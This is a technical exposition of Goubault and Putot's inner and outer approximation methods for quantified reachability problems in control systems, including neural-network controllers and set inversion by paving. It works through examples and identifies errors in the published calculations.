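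The rules must be continuous, because discontinuous rules may have no common solution. For example, suppose g2 copies x1, while g1 gives 1 when x2 is zero or negative and -1 otherwise. Then x1 = 1 gives x2 = 1, which requires x1 = -1, and x1 = -1 gives x2 = -1, which requires x1 = 1. If an output's derivative with respect to its own variable is never zero, the solution for that variable is unique and varies continuously. More generally, Goubault and Putot rely on a result by Goldsztejn that continuous rules exist for elementary functions, which combine arithmetic operations with functions such as sine and exponential.

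With several alternations, the order of the quantifiers also limits which variables each choice can depend on. In the prefix ∀x1 ∃x2 ∃x3 ∀x4 ∃x5 ∃x6, the values of x2 and x3 must not depend on x4. We therefore apply Brouwer's theorem to one block of existential quantifiers at a time. The rules for x2 and x3 involve only x1 and each other, so their fixed point does not depend on x4. Once x4 is known, a second fixed point gives x5 and x6.

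### Choosing an assignment

In the four-variable example, we can assign x1, x3 and x4 to the two outputs in eight ways, and only the assignment above gives a nonempty box. If we assign x1 to f2 instead, the interval for f2 grows to [-5, 3]. (Goubault and Putot print [-3, 3], which is a slip.) But x1 then also acts as a disturbance on f1, whose radius would be 3 - 1 - 1 - 2 = -1, so its interval and the box are both empty. If we swap x3 and x4, f1 has only x4, with coefficient 1, to cancel x3, with coefficient 3. The remaining assignments leave one output without any variable after the disturbance.

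To avoid trying all combinations, Goubault and Putot suggest a heuristic that assigns each variable to the output most sensitive to it. The algorithm already computes these sensitivities. In the example, x1 has coefficients 2 and -1, x3 has 3 and 1, and x4 has 1 and 5, so the heuristic gives the assignment that works.

It can also miss one. Consider

z1 = 3a + 2b, z2 = a + 1.5b,

with both variables under ∃. Each variable affects z1 more than z2, so the heuristic assigns both to z1 and the box is empty. If we assign b to z2, the radii are 3 - 2 = 1 and 1.5 - 1 = 0.5. The heuristic also depends on units, because measuring z2 in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its coefficients by 100. Dividing each sensitivity by the sum of all sensitivities of the same output removes this dependence, and here it selects the right assignment.

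Neither version accounts for the order of the quantifiers. If a disturbance affects an output, that output needs its own variable quantified after the disturbance, no matter how sensitive the output is to earlier variables. There are m^k ways to assign k variables to m outputs, so trying them all is safer for small problems.

### How much the box leaves out

The exact joint set of the four-variable example is a hexagon with area 460/7, or about 65.7. The inner box has area 24, which is 37% of the hexagon's area, and the outer box has area 120.

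Even the outer box does not touch the hexagon on any side. The joint set extends only from about -2.43 to 6.43 in z1, because x3 and x4 must cancel x2's effect on both outputs at once. The inner box covers 68% of the exact width in z1 and 39% in z2. Goubault and Putot report 78% and 40%, but they compare the box with a sampling estimate that is narrower than the exact set.

Part of the loss is unavoidable with boxes that have sides parallel to the axes, but the largest such box inside the hexagon has an area of about 46.6. The rest comes from treating controls as disturbances. For x1 we can avoid this, since it comes first in the prefix. If we fix x1 at a value c in both problems, the inner box is

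[1 + 2c, 3 + 2c] × [-4 - c, 2 - c].

The union of these boxes over all c in [-1, 1] is also an inner approximation. It contains the original inner box and has an area of 40.

The loss is small if each output depends mostly on its own variable. In one of the examples from 2020,

f = (5x1² + x2² - 2x1x2 - 4, x1² + 5x2² - 2x1x2 - 4),

with both variables in [0.9, 1.1]. The slope of each output is at least 6.8 in its own variable and at most 0.4 in size in the other one. The inner interval for each output alone is [-0.68, 0.68], and the joint inner box is [-0.64, 0.64]². With many outputs, however, small losses multiply. A box that covers 80% of the width in each of ten dimensions has only about 11% of the volume.

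### Skewed boxes

Sometimes every assignment gives an empty box although the joint set has a sizeable area. Goubault and Putot show this for

f = (2x1² - x1x2 - 1, x1² + x2² - 2),

again with both variables in [0.9, 1.1]. If we assign x1 to f1 and x2 to f2, the slope of f2 in x2 may be as small as 1.8 while its slope in x1 may be as large as 2.2, so x2 cannot be shown to cancel x1. If we swap them, f1 has to rely on x2, with a slope of at most 1.1 in size, against a slope of at least 2.5 in x1. With two variables and two outputs, the method works only if each output responds more strongly to its own variable than to the other one.

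The set has an area but lies at an angle to the axes, so we can change the axes. We choose an invertible matrix C and apply the method to g = Cf. This is valid for every quantifier prefix because z = f(x) holds exactly when Cz = g(x) does. Multiplying the points of an inner box for g by C⁻¹ gives an inner approximation for f. This approximation is called a skewed box, and in two dimensions it is a parallelogram.

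The usual C is the inverse of the matrix of slopes at the centre. Here it gives

g1 = (2f1 + f2)/8, g2 = (3f2 - 2f1)/8.

The slope of g1 in x1 lies between 0.85 and 1.15, the slope of g2 in x2 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other two slopes are at most 0.05 in absolute value. The inner box for g therefore has radii 0.1 × (0.85 - 0.05) = 0.08 and 0.1 × (0.9 - 0.05) = 0.085. The corresponding parallelogram for f has area 0.218, and the true set has area 0.32.

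If there are more variables than outputs, the matrix of slopes is not square and we have to choose the directions of the sides. In the four-variable example, sides parallel to the effects of x1 and x4, which are (2, -1) and (1, 5), give an area of 34.5. The directions of x3 and x4 give 27.1, and those of x1 and x3 give an empty set.

Skewing cannot help if the true set has almost no area. This happens in the system with a small neural network controller from the first section, where Goubault and Putot found that the sampled pairs (x1, x2) end up close to a curve. Skewing may also fail if the slopes vary too much over the input box. In another of Goubault and Putot's examples, the skewed box was empty until they bounded the slopes separately on ten nested layers around the centre. A second-order expansion gave a very similar result.

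### First-order methods and zonotopes

The boxes above use only bounds on the slopes. First-order methods instead split the function into an affine part and a remainder, as we did for g in the previous section. For one output, Goubault and Putot compare the two approaches on x³ + x² + x + 1 over [-0.25, 0.25], where the exact range is about [0.797, 1.328]. Their slope bounds give the inner approximation [0.875, 1.125]. The affine part 1 + x has the range [0.75, 1.25] and the remainder lies in [0, 0.109], which together give [0.859, 1.25]. Part of the gain arises because the slope bound they used is loose. With the smallest true slope, 0.6875, the older slope method gives [0.828, 1.172], which is still narrower than the first-order result.

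*Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, the 2026 journal version, develops such first-order methods for arbitrary prefixes. For several outputs, Goubault and Putot's course slides replace intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several line segments. Parallelograms and the hexagon above are zonotopes.

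We still work through the prefix from right to left. An ∃-variable widens the set by a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of the variable's segment to every point of the set. A ∀-variable shrinks it by a Minkowski difference, which keeps only the points that stay in the set whichever point of the segment we add. In the four-variable example:

1. ∃x3 ∃x4 gives a parallelogram around (2, -1), consisting of the points (2, -1) + s(3, 1) + t(1, 5) with s and t in [-1, 1].
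2. The effect of x2 is (1, -1), which equals 3/7 of (3, 1) minus 2/7 of (1, 5). ∀x2 therefore shrinks the range of s to [-4/7, 4/7] and that of t to [-5/7, 5/7].
3. ∃x1 slides this smaller parallelogram along (2, -1) in both directions, which produces the hexagon.

The result is exact, without restricting any variable to a single output. In the slides, Fourier-Motzkin elimination gives the same set after lengthy calculations, by removing one variable at a time from a system of linear inequalities.

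For a nonlinear function, the remainder again becomes an extra variable, quantified by ∃ for an outer approximation and by ∀ for an inner one. The ∀ goes just before the last block of ∃-variables, although the true remainder depends on those variables. Brouwer's theorem justifies this step as well. Suppose a continuous rule gives the last ∃-variables for every possible remainder ρ. These variables produce an actual remainder in the same box as ρ, so the function from ρ to the actual remainder has a fixed point, where the assumed and actual remainders agree.

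In the quadratic example, the remainder lies in [-0.00125, 0.03] × [0, 0.02]. Shrinking the parallelogram of the affine part by this box leaves an area of 0.280.

| Inner approximation | Area in the four-variable example | Area in the quadratic example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 24 | Empty |
| Best skewed box above | 34.5 | 0.218 |
| First-order zonotope | 65.7 | 0.280 |
| Exact set | 65.7 | 0.320 |

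The outer approximation of the quadratic example also gets tighter, with an area of 0.81 for the plain box, 0.44 for the skewed box and 0.36 for the zonotope.

In two dimensions, the Minkowski difference of two zonotopes is either a zonotope or empty. In three or more dimensions, it may be a more complicated polyhedron, and sums and differences of general polyhedra can take doubly exponential time to compute. Goubault and Putot therefore propose using Matthias Althoff's algorithms to replace each difference with a zonotope inside or around it. This keeps the running time polynomial. Their joint result for the vehicle, which has three outputs, still uses plain boxes.

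## Computing the sets for a control system

The bounds in the last two sections depend only on the value of a function f at one reference point and the size of its derivatives. We can obtain both for the flow of a differential equation, even if the flow has no explicit formula, by solving differential equations with guaranteed error bounds.

### From a differential equation to an enclosure

The procedure has four steps:

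1. Divide the time horizon into control periods and hold every control and disturbance constant within each period. N periods with one control and one disturbance give 2N variables besides the initial state. Write the quantifier prefix for all of them.
2. Choose a reference value for each variable and compute an outer approximation of the trajectory that these values produce, called the central trajectory.
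3. Compute outer approximations of the flow's derivatives with respect to every variable, over the whole box of variables.
4. Insert the results into the formula for one output. For several outputs, first assign each control to one of them.

In step 2, Goubault and Putot use a Taylor method, which follows the trajectory in short time steps. For each step, the method first finds a rough interval R that contains the solution throughout the step. A guess R is correct if c + [0, h] × F(R) lies inside R, where ẋ = F(x) is the equation, h is the step length and c is the starting value. The method then computes a much tighter result from a Taylor expansion at the start of the step, using R only to bound the remainder.

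Take ẋ = -x with x(0) = 1 and h = 0.5, and guess R = [0.5, 1]. The test gives 1 + [0, 0.5] × [-1, -0.5] = [0.5, 1], so the guess is correct. The third-order expansion is

1 - 0.5 + 0.5²/2 - (0.5³/6) × [0.5, 1] ⊆ [0.604, 0.615],

and the true value is about 0.6065.

For step 3, let ẋ = F(x, p), where p is an input or an initial value. Differentiating both sides with respect to p gives the variational equation

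d/dt (∂x/∂p) = (∂F/∂x)(∂x/∂p) + ∂F/∂p.

At time 0, the derivative ∂x/∂p is 1 if p is the initial value of x and 0 otherwise. The variational equation is an ordinary differential equation, so the same Taylor method encloses its solution. The derivative with respect to the arrival time is F, so it needs no extra equation.

For ẋ = -x, the derivative J with respect to x0 satisfies J̇ = -J and J(0) = 1, so J(0.5) also lies in [0.604, 0.615]. If x0 ranges over [1, 2], the central trajectory starts at 1.5 and ends in [0.906, 0.922] at t = 0.5. The slope bounds from the first section, with radius 0.5, give the inner approximation [0.620, 1.208] and the outer approximation [0.598, 1.230]. The true set is about [0.607, 1.213].

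Goubault and Putot note that a loose inner approximation at one time does not affect later ones, because these inner approximations rely only on outer ones. If the gap between the inner and outer approximations becomes too large, one can shorten the time steps or raise the order of the expansion. The same enclosures can be used for several quantifier prefixes. For the car with two uncertain gains, a single computation of about one second gave the maximal, robust and minimal sets. When the gains could vary over time, the gap grew noticeably.

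Solving the variational equation can take up most of the computation time, because n state variables and k uncertain quantities require n·k additional equations. Goubault and Putot tested the method on the take-off of a small quadrotor, using a nonlinear model with 14 state variables and uncertain initial values for the altitude and two rotation rates. For five seconds of flight, computing the outer approximation alone took 6.3 seconds on a laptop, while computing both the inner and outer approximations took 996 seconds.

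### The vehicle's forward position

We can now return to the vehicle for which exact quantifier elimination timed out:

ẋ = cos θ + b, ẏ = sin θ, θ̇ = a.

As before, x0 and y0 lie in [-0.1, 0.1], while θ0, a and b lie in [-0.01, 0.01]. There is a single control period, and the quantifier prefix is ∃a ∃x0 ∃y0 ∃θ0 ∀b ∃t ∈ [0, 0.5]. Setting all variables except t to zero gives the central trajectory x = t, y = 0, θ = 0.

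The heading θ0 + at stays between -0.015 and 0.015 radians. The variational equation gives the following derivatives, where the integrals run over s from 0 to t:

| With respect to | x | y | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| θ0 | -∫ sin θ ds | ∫ cos θ ds | 1 |
| a | -∫ s·sin θ ds | ∫ s·cos θ ds | t |
| b | t | 0 | 0 |
| t | cos θ + b | sin θ | a |

For x alone, Goubault and Putot work through the quantifier prefix from right to left. The vehicle's speed is at least about 0.99, so ∃t gives [0, 0.495]. The derivative with respect to b is at most 0.5, so ∀b removes 0.005 at each end and leaves [0.005, 0.490]. The derivatives with respect to θ0 and a may be zero, so these variables add nothing to the interval. Finally, ∃x0 widens it to [-0.095, 0.590], which is the inner approximation. The outer approximation is about [-0.1, 0.605], and quantifier elimination gave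 [-0.1, 0.595].

This inner approximation is valid but counts the disturbance twice. The effect of t is measured from t = 0 and already includes the worst case, in which b slows the vehicle to 0.99. The calculation then subtracts another 0.005 for b, as if the reference time were 0.5. At t = 0 the increment of b is zero, like that of the wind in the moving-point example. If we use t = 0 throughout and take the speed to be at least 0.9898, the inner approximation becomes about [-0.1, 0.5949]. The remaining gap of less than 0.0001 comes from the heading, and we can close it by fixing θ0 = a = 0, since restricting the controls keeps an inner approximation valid.

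The outer approximation improves when the reference time is 0.5. Choosing an earlier time can only move the vehicle back, the quantifier ∀b lowers the upper end by 0.005, and the heading cannot raise it because cos θ is at most 1. The upper end is therefore 0.5 - 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.595. With the lower end from t = 0, this gives the exact set [-0.1, 0.595].

### A sine computed in degrees

The effect of t on y depends on sin θ. The 2023 preprint gives sin(0.015)/2 as 1.309·10⁻⁴, but this is the value for 0.015 degrees. The angle in the variational equation is in radians, so the correct value is about 0.0075. As a check, a vehicle that travels 0.5 at a heading of 0.015 radians moves sideways by about 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075.

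The published bounds for single outputs remain valid despite the error. The heading has almost no effect on x. The published outer approximation for y is [-0.1076, 0.1076], and the true set extends only to about 0.10625. The bound is large enough because it adds separate terms for θ0 and a, which together exceed the drift. The inner approximation [-0.1, 0.1] comes from y0 alone.

In the joint problem, however, the error invalidates the proof. Goubault and Putot look for all triples (x, y, θ) that the vehicle can reach, allowing a tolerance of 1.31·10⁻⁴ in y and 0.005 in θ. They assign x0 and t to x, y0 and the y-tolerance δ to y, and θ0, a and the θ-tolerance to θ. Without the variables that have no effect on y, its scalar problem is

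∀a ∀θ0 ∃y0 ∀t ∃δ, y = φ_y + δ.

Only δ comes after t, so the tolerance must be at least as large as the effect of t. A tolerance of 1.31·10⁻⁴ is just enough for the value in degrees. In radians, the effect is about 0.0075, so the interval for y is empty, which makes the whole inner box empty. With a tolerance of 0.0075, δ cancels t, y0 contributes 0.1, and the published bounds for θ0 and a subtract 0.005 and 0.0025. This gives the published range [-0.0925, 0.0925], but requires a tolerance 57 times as large as the published one.

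Goubault and colleagues repeat this error in a later paper, where they give 6.545·10⁻⁷ and 1.309·10⁻⁶ as the effects of a and θ0 on x in the backward version of the problem. In radians, the same calculation gives about 3.75·10⁻⁵ and 7.5·10⁻⁵. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, describes tighter first-order methods but does not mention a correction.

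### A valid proof with the small tolerance

The published box lies inside the true set, even with the tolerance of 1.31·10⁻⁴. In the scalar problem for y, t is a disturbance that may take any value in [0, 0.5]. But for a given target, the arrival time varies by only about 0.01, because b changes the vehicle's speed by at most 1% in either direction.

We can use this fact by restricting t to a short window [τ - 0.0051, τ + 0.0051] and choosing τ to suit the target. This is another restriction of an ∃-variable, so the inner approximation remains valid. The window must satisfy two conditions:

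- In x, varying t within the window must cancel the disturbance. It moves the vehicle by at least 0.00504 in each direction, while b shifts it by at most 0.01τ, which is less than 0.00495 for τ up to 0.4949.
- In y, the tolerance must cancel the remaining effect of t. This is now at most 0.0051 × 0.015, or about 0.000077, so 0.000131 is enough.

Each τ gives an inner box that extends about 0.1 to either side of x = τ. As τ runs from 0.0051 to 0.4949, the boxes cover the whole range of x. The last row of the table shows their union.

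| Joint inner approximation | Tolerance in y | x | y | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with an invalid proof | 0.000131 | [-0.095, 0.590] | [-0.0925, 0.0925] | [-0.01, 0.01] |
| Same method in radians | 0.0075 | [-0.0948, 0.5898] | [-0.0925, 0.0925] | [-0.01, 0.01] |
| Reference time 0 | 0.0075 | [-0.1, 0.5949] | [-0.1, 0.1] | [-0.01, 0.01] |
| Short time windows | 0.000131 | [-0.0998, 0.5949] | [-0.0938, 0.0938] | [-0.015, 0.015] |

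All four rows allow a tolerance of 0.005 in θ. With the same tolerances as the published box, the short windows give a larger box and a valid proof. The target's x-coordinate nearly determines the arrival time, and the short windows help because they restore this connection, which the scalar problems had lost.

### What the benchmarks measure

Besides the random linear functions with up to 2,000 variables described earlier, Goubault and Putot tested their Julia program on a motion-planning problem for the same vehicle over k control periods:

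∃x0 ∃θ0 ∃a1 ∀b1 ... ∃ak ∀bk ∃δ, x = xk + δ,

where xk is the vehicle's x-coordinate after k periods. With 25 periods, the computation took 9.4 seconds. With 50 periods, which give 104 variables and 51 alternations, it took 149 seconds. Doubling the number of periods thus made it about 16 times slower.

These results show that the number of alternations is not an obstacle in itself, but they do not test the whole procedure for control systems. All the large problems have a single output, so they avoid the losses that occur when several outputs depend on the same controls. The only benchmark with two outputs is the linear example with four variables from the previous section. The motion-planning function is also an explicit formula with sums of sines, so the program does not need to enclose trajectories or solve a variational equation, the steps that probably took most of the computing time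 for the quadrotor.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence of precision. For linear functions with one output, the bounds are exact by the theorem. For motion planning, Goubault and Putot give no measure of tightness because sampling becomes too slow. Even with two periods, they could take at most 30 samples in each of seven dimensions, which they consider unrepresentative.

The size of the tolerance δ also matters. It is described as small, but its value is not stated. With the ranges of the original vehicle, the slope of xk with respect to each turning rate may be zero, so under the slope bounds the controls cannot cancel any disturbance. The tolerance then has to absorb all the disturbances. Each b shifts the vehicle by up to 0.005 per period, so a nonempty inner approximation over 50 periods requires a tolerance of at least 0.25.

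### Neural networks in the control loop

A neural network can take the place of the controller. Goubault and Putot (2022), in *RINO*, present a tool for such systems, whose name stands for "Robust INner and Outer reachability". The network h reads the state at the start of each control period and outputs a control that stays constant until the next period:

ẋ = F(x, h(x(τk)), w) for t between τk and τk+1.

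The Taylor method needs few changes. Its time grid must include the moments at which the control changes, and it uses intervals or zonotopes to evaluate the network on sets of states. The variational equation also needs the network's derivative, because changing the initial state changes the control. This derivative is easy to compute for smooth activation functions such as tanh(x), whose derivative is 1 - tanh²(x). The inner approximations do not cover ReLU networks.

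A network with one neuron shows how the pieces fit together. Let a point start at x0 in [0.4, 0.6] and move with velocity -tanh(x0) + w for half a unit of time. It ends at

x0 - 0.5·tanh(x0) + 0.5w.

The derivative with respect to x0 is 1 - 0.5(1 - tanh²(x0)), which lies between 0.572 and 0.645. The central trajectory ends at about 0.269. Without a disturbance, the inner approximation is [0.212, 0.326] and the outer one is [0.204, 0.334], while the true set is about [0.210, 0.331]. If w ranges over [-0.05, 0.05], the inner approximation of the robust set shrinks by 0.025 at each end, to [0.237, 0.301].

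RINO's robust sets have the prefix ∀w ∃x0. A trained network determines the control, so only the initial state can compensate for the disturbance. RINO does not handle prefixes such as ∃∀∃, although the theorem for arbitrary prefixes would need the same kind of bounds on the trajectory and its derivatives.

Goubault and Putot compared RINO with Verisig 2.0, which rewrites a sigmoid or tanh network as a system of differential equations, and with ReachNN*, which approximates the network by polynomials. They report that RINO is faster at comparable precision. However, its inner approximations lost accuracy in the continuous-time version of a benchmark where a network with two layers of 200 neurons drives a car up a hill. Goubault and Putot left the cause to investigate later.

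Two methods compute inner approximations for systems that move in discrete steps. The first computes new inner and outer sets from the previous ones at each step. It is fast, but once an inner approximation is empty, all later ones are empty too. The second computes only outer approximations of the repeated function and its derivatives, then derives the inner approximation from them at each step. On a five-variable model of how honeybees choose a nest site, the first method took 1.7 seconds for 800 steps, but its results were imprecise and later diverged. The second took 57 seconds for 1,500 steps, and its results remained usable.

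All these inner approximations rely on outer bounds for the derivatives, so better outer methods can improve them too. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) identify a weakness of Taylor expansions on wide sets. A sigmoid is smooth for real inputs but becomes infinite at certain complex ones, and its Taylor series diverges beyond the distance from the expansion point to the nearest of these. This distance shrinks as the sigmoid gets steeper, and raising the degree of the expansion does not help beyond it.

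Chebyshev polynomials avoid the problem because they approximate the function over the whole interval instead of around one point. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [-1, 1], Xie and Alanwar's Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. Their method computes only outer approximations. Its guarantees apply to a discretized version of the system, so covering the continuous flow requires adding a bound on the discretization error.

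### Other inner approximations of reachable sets

Several other methods avoid derivatives with respect to the inputs. One follows the system backward in time. A state is reachable from X0 if a trajectory that ends there started in X0, so we can choose a box Z and compute an outer approximation of the starting points of all trajectories that end in Z. If this approximation lies inside X0, then Z is an inner approximation of the reachable set. For ẋ = -x with X0 = [1, 2] and t = 0.5, trajectories that end in [0.62, 1.2] started within [1.02, 1.98]. This interval lies inside X0, so every state in [0.62, 1.2] is reachable.

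The backward method treats all state variables together, so it does not need to assign controls to outputs. It also extends to some quantified problems. If the test succeeds for one fixed control and all disturbances, it proves a statement of the form ∃u ∀w ∃x0. But the initial state in that statement may depend on the disturbance, so the test does not prove the vehicle's requirement, where ∃x0 comes before ∀b and only the arrival time can depend on b.

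Another approach uses the boundary of the reachable set. Without inputs, the flow at a fixed time maps the boundary of X0 to the boundary of the reachable set, because different initial states lead to different final states and the flow is continuous in both directions. Godard, Jaulin and Massé, in *Inner and outer approximation of the image of a set*, cover the boundary of the image with parallelepipeds. Each remaining connected region lies entirely inside or entirely outside the set, so checking one point shows which. The method is designed for functions with as many outputs as inputs. But controls and disturbances add inputs, and the boundary alone does not determine the order in which they are chosen.

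Goubault and Putot also describe a method that starts from an outer approximation and scales it down until a boundary test shows that it lies inside the reachable set. The method can use curved sets, which often fit a nonlinear system's reachable set better than a box. A simpler method works for linear systems with convex sets of initial states and inputs, because their reachable sets are convex. If every point of the outer approximation is within ε of the true set, the Minkowski difference of the outer approximation and a ball of radius ε is an inner approximation.

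These methods can be good alternatives to the derivative bounds for a maximal reachable set, where every variable has an ∃, especially if the shape of the set matters. If the requirement contains a tolerance after the disturbance, the derivative bounds have the advantage of handling the complete quantifier prefix. Hamilton-Jacobi methods also allow continuous feedback, but Goubault and Putot note that for models of the quadrotor's size, these methods require linearizing the model and decomposing it into parts with at most six dimensions.

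## Finding every initial state or input that satisfies the formula

The bounds in the previous sections describe the outputs that a system can reach under a given quantifier prefix. In their 2026 paper, Goubault and colleagues use these bounds for the inverse problem of finding a robust input set. For a domain D and a prefix over the remaining variables p, this set is

Σ = {x ∈ D | ∀p1 ∃p2 ..., f(x, p) ∈ G}.

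Their method cuts D into boxes and uses the output bounds to prove that a whole box lies inside or outside Σ.

### Paving the domain

The algorithm starts with a list that contains only the box D, and with a precision ε.

1. Take a box X off the list.
2. If the inside test succeeds for X, label X "inside".
3. Otherwise, if the outside test succeeds, label X "outside".
4. Otherwise, if the longest side of X is at most ε, label X "undecided".
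5. Otherwise, bisect X and put both halves on the list.
6. Stop when the list is empty.

The inside boxes form an inner approximation of Σ. Adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation.

Jaulin and Walter (1993) call this loop SIVIA, for "set inversion via interval analysis", in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*. Set inversion means finding all x for which f(x) lies in a given set. They used it to find all parameter values for which a model agrees with every measurement to within a known error. Without quantifiers, the tests are simple. Interval arithmetic gives a box that contains f(X), and X is inside if that box lies in the goal set, or outside if the box doesn't intersect it.

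A box that contains points of both Σ and its complement cannot pass either test, so some boxes along the boundary of Σ normally remain undecided, and with good tests these are the only undecided boxes.

### Inclusion tests from output bounds

With quantifiers, the tests need more than interval arithmetic. We write out the implicit ∃z ∈ G at the end of the prefix and put a quantifier for x at the front:

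R∀ = {ζ | ∀x ∈ X ∀p1 ∃p2 ... ∃z ∈ G, f(x, p) - z = ζ}
R∃ = {ζ | ∃x ∈ X ∀p1 ∃p2 ... ∃z ∈ G, f(x, p) - z = ζ}

The whole box X lies in Σ exactly when 0 belongs to R∀, and X contains at least one point of Σ exactly when 0 belongs to R∃. Both sets are solutions of quantified reachability problems, so the bounds for arbitrary prefixes apply to them:

- X is inside if 0 lies in an inner approximation of R∀.
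- X is outside if 0 does not lie in an outer approximation of R∃.

In the moving-point example, the point must end in [0.8, 1.3] at t = 1, and the controller does not know the wind. The requirement is ∃u ∀w, x0 + u + w ∈ [0.8, 1.3], and we found by hand that it holds for x0 in [0, 0.1]. To test this box, we use the prefix ∀x0 ∃u ∀w ∃z. At the centre of all ranges, x0 + u + w - z is 0.05 - 1.05 = -1. Reading the prefix from right to left, we add 0.25 to the radius for ∃z, subtract 0.2 for ∀w, add 1 for ∃u and subtract 0.05 for ∀x0. The radius is therefore 1, and the resulting interval [-2, 0] contains 0, so the whole box is inside. For the box [-0.1, -0.01], the outside test gives [-2.2, -0.01], which does not contain 0, so the whole box is outside.

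### Tests with the negated prefix

A point is outside Σ exactly when the negated statement holds for it, with every ∀ and ∃ exchanged and G replaced by its complement. This gives two more tests:

- X is inside if 0 does not lie in an outer approximation of the set for ∃x, the negated prefix and the complement of G.
- X is outside if 0 lies in an inner approximation of the set for ∀x, the negated prefix and the complement of G.

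For a single output and slope bounds, each of these tests gives the same answer as its counterpart, because the two computed sets are complements. With several outputs, the answers can differ, and inner approximations lose accuracy because each control can be used for only one output. Goubault and colleagues therefore expect the two tests based on outer approximations to do better. These tests use the original prefix to prove that a box is outside the set and the negated prefix to prove that it is inside.

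For the inside test, this advantage is doubtful when the requirement contains an ∃. The complement of a two-dimensional box is a union of four half-planes. Each output on its own can take any value in this union, so bounds computed one output at a time never exclude 0. Testing the half-planes separately does not help either. Suppose f = (1.5 + p, 1.5 - p) and the requirement is that f lies in G = [-1, 1]² for some p ∈ [-1, 1]. The first output needs p ≤ -0.5 and the second needs p ≥ 0.5, so no p works. But f does not stay in any one half-plane for all p, so four separate tests would wrongly report that the requirement holds. The paper's numerical results all concern one output at a time, so they do not show how the tests compare for several outputs.

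### A solution set in three pieces

Goubault and colleagues illustrate the method with the set of all x such that

∀p ∈ [0, 1/4], p² - (x - 1)(x - 2)(x - 3) ∈ [-1/4, 1/4].

Let c(x) = -(x - 1)(x - 2)(x - 3). Since p² takes all values from 0 to 1/16, the requirement holds exactly when c(x) lies in [-1/4, 3/16]. The cubic is in this interval near each of its roots 1, 2 and 3, and leaves it between them, since c(1.5) = -0.375 and c(2.5) = 0.375. The solution set therefore consists of three intervals, approximately [0.917, 1.162], [1.730, 2.195] and [2.888, 3.107].

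A local method works around one point. If it starts at x = 1 and enlarges a box for as long as it can prove that the requirement holds, it must stop before 1.162 and misses the other two pieces. Paving finds all three pieces because it covers the whole domain.

To prove that the box [17/18, 19/18] is inside, we need an inner approximation for p² + c(x) - z under the prefix ∀x ∀p ∃z:

- The slope in x is at most 253/108 in size and the radius is 1/18, so ∀x removes 253/1944.
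- The slope in p is at most 1/2 and the radius is 1/8, so ∀p removes 1/16.
- The slope in z has size 1 and the radius is 1/4, so ∃z adds 1/4.

At the centre, where x = 1, p = 1/8 and z = 0, the value is 1/64. The radius is 1/4 - 1/16 - 253/1944 = 892/15552, and 1/64 = 243/15552, so the interval is

[-649/15552, 1135/15552] ≈ [-0.042, 0.073].

It contains 0, so the whole box belongs to the solution set. The same calculation succeeds for boxes around 1 as large as [0.93, 1.07].

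For the box [0, 1/2], the outside test uses the prefix ∃x ∀p ∃z. The value at the centre is 29/8. The quantifier ∃x extends the range by 11/4 on each side, ∀p removes nothing because the slope in p may be zero, and ∃z extends it by another 1/4 on each side. The result is [5/8, 53/8], which does not contain 0.

### Starting positions for the vehicle

Goubault and colleagues also apply the tests to a flow, again using the vehicle with an uncertain push b along the x-axis. They look for every x0 in [-0.1, 0.1] from which the vehicle can reach an x-coordinate in [0.49, 1] by time 0.5. The quantifier prefix is ∃a ∃y0 ∃θ0 ∀b ∃t. Under the worst b, the vehicle can advance by 0.495, so the exact set of x0 is [-0.005, 0.1].

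They correctly prove that [0.05, 0.1] is inside, but they also conclude that [-0.1, 0] is outside. The second conclusion is false because a vehicle that starts at 0 reaches 0.495 whatever b is. Their calculation adds the goal interval instead of subtracting it, and reverses the interval for t as if t were universally quantified. Done correctly with reference time 0, the outside test gives [-1.1, 0.015] for this box. That interval contains 0, so the algorithm would bisect the box.

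With suitable reference times, as in the section on one output, two calculations solve the whole problem. For the inside test on [-0.005, 0.1], we fix a = θ0 = 0 and take t = 0 as the reference. Then ∃z gives [-1, -0.49], ∃t widens this to [-1, 0.005], ∀b removes nothing at time 0, and ∀x0 narrows the interval to [-0.9, 0], which contains 0. For the outside test, we take t = 0.5 as the reference. The upper end of the interval is then 0.5 - 0.49 - 0.005 plus the largest x0 in the box. This is negative for every box to the left of -0.005, so they are all outside.

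### Which parameters may be split

Bisecting x is not always enough. In the cubic example, the inside test bounds p² by 1/64 ± 1/16, or [-3/64, 5/64], although its true range is [0, 4/64]. Even for a tiny box X, the test succeeds only if c(x) is between -13/64 and 11/64, while the true limits are -16/64 and 12/64. The outside test uses only the midpoint value of p², 1/64, and succeeds only if c(x) is below -17/64 or above 15/64. Values of x for which c(x) lies between -17/64 and -13/64, or between 11/64 and 15/64, therefore stay undecided however small the boxes get.

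Cutting the range of p into pieces tightens the slope bounds, but the quantifiers decide which tests may use the pieces.

Splitting an ∃-variable that follows a ∀ can lose solutions, because each half may be too small to contain a response to every disturbance, as happened with ∀x ∃y, x + y = 0. It cannot add false solutions, so the inside test may split such variables and accept a box as soon as one piece works.

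Splitting the range of a ∀-variable that follows an ∃ can only add solutions, because the ∃-variable can then take a different value for each half. For example, ∃u ∀w, |u + w| ≤ 0.5 is false when both variables range over [-1, 1]. If the range of w is split, however, u = 0.5 works for all w in [-1, 0], and u = -0.5 works for all w in [0, 1]. The outside test may still split such variables, because a formula that is false on one half is also false on the whole range.

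Splitting the ranges of ∀- and ∃-variables together generally gives neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Goubault and colleagues avoid this by fixing variables at midpoints. For the inside test, they cut the range of each ∃-variable into pieces and keep only the midpoint of each piece. Restricting a control to a few values can only shrink the set, so the result is still an inner approximation. Once the controls are fixed, only ∀-variables remain before z, and splitting their ranges doesn't change the set. The test succeeds if some combination of midpoints works for every piece of the ∀-variables' ranges.

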